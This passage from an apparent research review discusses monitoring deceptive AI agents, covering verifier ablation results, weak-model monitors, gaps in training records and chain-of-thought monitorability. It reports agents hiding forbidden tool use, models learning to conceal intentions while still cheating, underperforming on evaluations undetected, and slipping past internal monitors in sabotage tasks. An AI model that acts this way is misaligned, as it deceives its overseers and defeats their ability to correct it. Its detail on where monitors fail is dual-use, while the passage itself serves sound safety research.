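These results come from a single preprint. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, graded deception in the role-play and agreed with people on 93.3% of 480 samples. It disagreed with them on about 7%, which is as large as the 6.3% deception rate that remained after the game, so that final figure is uncertain. Errors of that size could not account for the whole fall from 93.4%.

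SearchQA and WebShop are also easy tests for a monitor. The rule against using the tool and any calls to it both appear in the record, so the researchers could count violations with a short program. After ordinary RL, the agents usually broke the rule openly, and hid the violation in only 5 to 15% of SearchQA episodes. An agent that chose misleading evidence for a report would be harder to catch, because no rule would specifically forbid what it did.

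Much of the effect came from the verifier. Li and colleagues removed parts of it and repeated the training, and the results were consistent with their main SearchQA experiment on Qwen3-4B.

| Verifier | True accusations rejected | False accusations accepted | Estimated ε / c | Forbidden tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 0.00% |
| Complete, Gemma-3-4B | 24.3% | 6.9% | 0.485 | 0.45% |
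| Without the quotation-and-support format | 9.0% | 4.3% | 0.18 | 0.09% |
| Without text matching | 2.5% | 50.6% | 1.01 | 99.86% |
| Without reasoning | 87.1% | 0.0% | 1.74 | 99.99% |

Removing either text matching or reasoning from the verifier brought forbidden tool use back to almost 100%. Without text matching, the verifier accepted half of the false accusations. An agent that is likely to be punished whether or not it uses the forbidden tool has little incentive to avoid it. Without reasoning, the verifier rejected most of the true accusations, so using the tool usually went unpunished.

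All the verifiers with an estimated error below c/2 kept the agent honest, and both of those above it failed. This agrees with Theorem 2, although the two failing verifiers had estimated errors so far above c/2 that they don't show where the limit lies. The estimates are also a weaker measure than the theorem requires, because each is twice the larger of the two average error rates, whereas ε is the largest error on any single case. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time overall could be wrong every time about one kind of excuse, and training would push the agent towards that excuse.

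A weaker model can serve as the monitor. Li and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B to monitor Qwen3-8B. It caught less at first and usually needed more updates, but the final results were about the same. Deception in the role-play ended at 5.6 ± 13.5%, and compliant success at 47.8 ± 0.4% on SearchQA and 85.2 ± 7.2% on WebShop. This is encouraging for supervising AIs more capable than their overseers. However, the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the same model as the agent, so the experiment doesn't show that weak models can do all of the oversight.

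### What the record leaves out

More training makes a monitor better at reading the record but doesn't add information to it. Suppose the CUDA agent runs an installation script stored on another machine, and the record contains only the command that starts it. The record is the same whether the script logs its errors or discards them, so neither the monitor nor the verifier can tell which it does. The theorems don't cover this case because a perfect verifier counts only deception that the trajectory contains.

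*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves the same limitation for a monitor that can consult the whole history of training. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check in place of a human rating.) The proof compares two worlds in which different answers are correct but the automatic check gives the same rewards. Training starts from the same policy in both worlds, so the first answer, its reward and the resulting update are the same. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The training record is therefore identical in both worlds, and no monitor that uses only that record can reliably detect the wrong answers in both.

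Developers therefore have to decide what to record before they train the monitor. A monitor of software installations needs a record of the commands, the contents of any scripts and the state of the machine afterwards. It will still miss effects that appear later or on systems outside the record.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning can detect a plan to hide an error before the agent carries it out. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that when developers use a monitor's verdicts to penalise the reasoning in training, the model can learn to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

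OpenAI tries to avoid this by keeping the reasoning out of the reward. In a May 2026 announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, it said that it does not penalise misaligned reasoning during RL. It also disclosed that it had accidentally shown this reasoning to some graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward. OpenAI corrected the error and found no clear evidence of harm to monitoring. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

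The monitor in Li and colleagues' game reads the full trajectory, which in the role-play includes the agent's private reasoning, and its findings lower the reward. The agents became more honest towards users, but none of the reported measures shows whether their reasoning stayed candid. A developer who wanted to keep that reasoning as independent evidence could show the training monitor only actions and their effects, and give the reasoning to a separate monitor that doesn't affect the reward.

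Reasoning may become less informative even with such precautions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that RL at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. In March 2026, the company reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra had more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

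OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline in the standard monitoring tests. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, which can catch misconduct even when the model's reasoning shows no sign of it.

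Changes in model design could reduce the evidence further. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

Some of the damage may be reversible when models still write out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an experiment that first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the visible tests for programming problems while evading a monitor of its reasoning, then trained it to make its reasoning informative again. After the second stage, the share of programs that were actually correct rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and a monitor kept fixed throughout detected the remaining cheating more easily.
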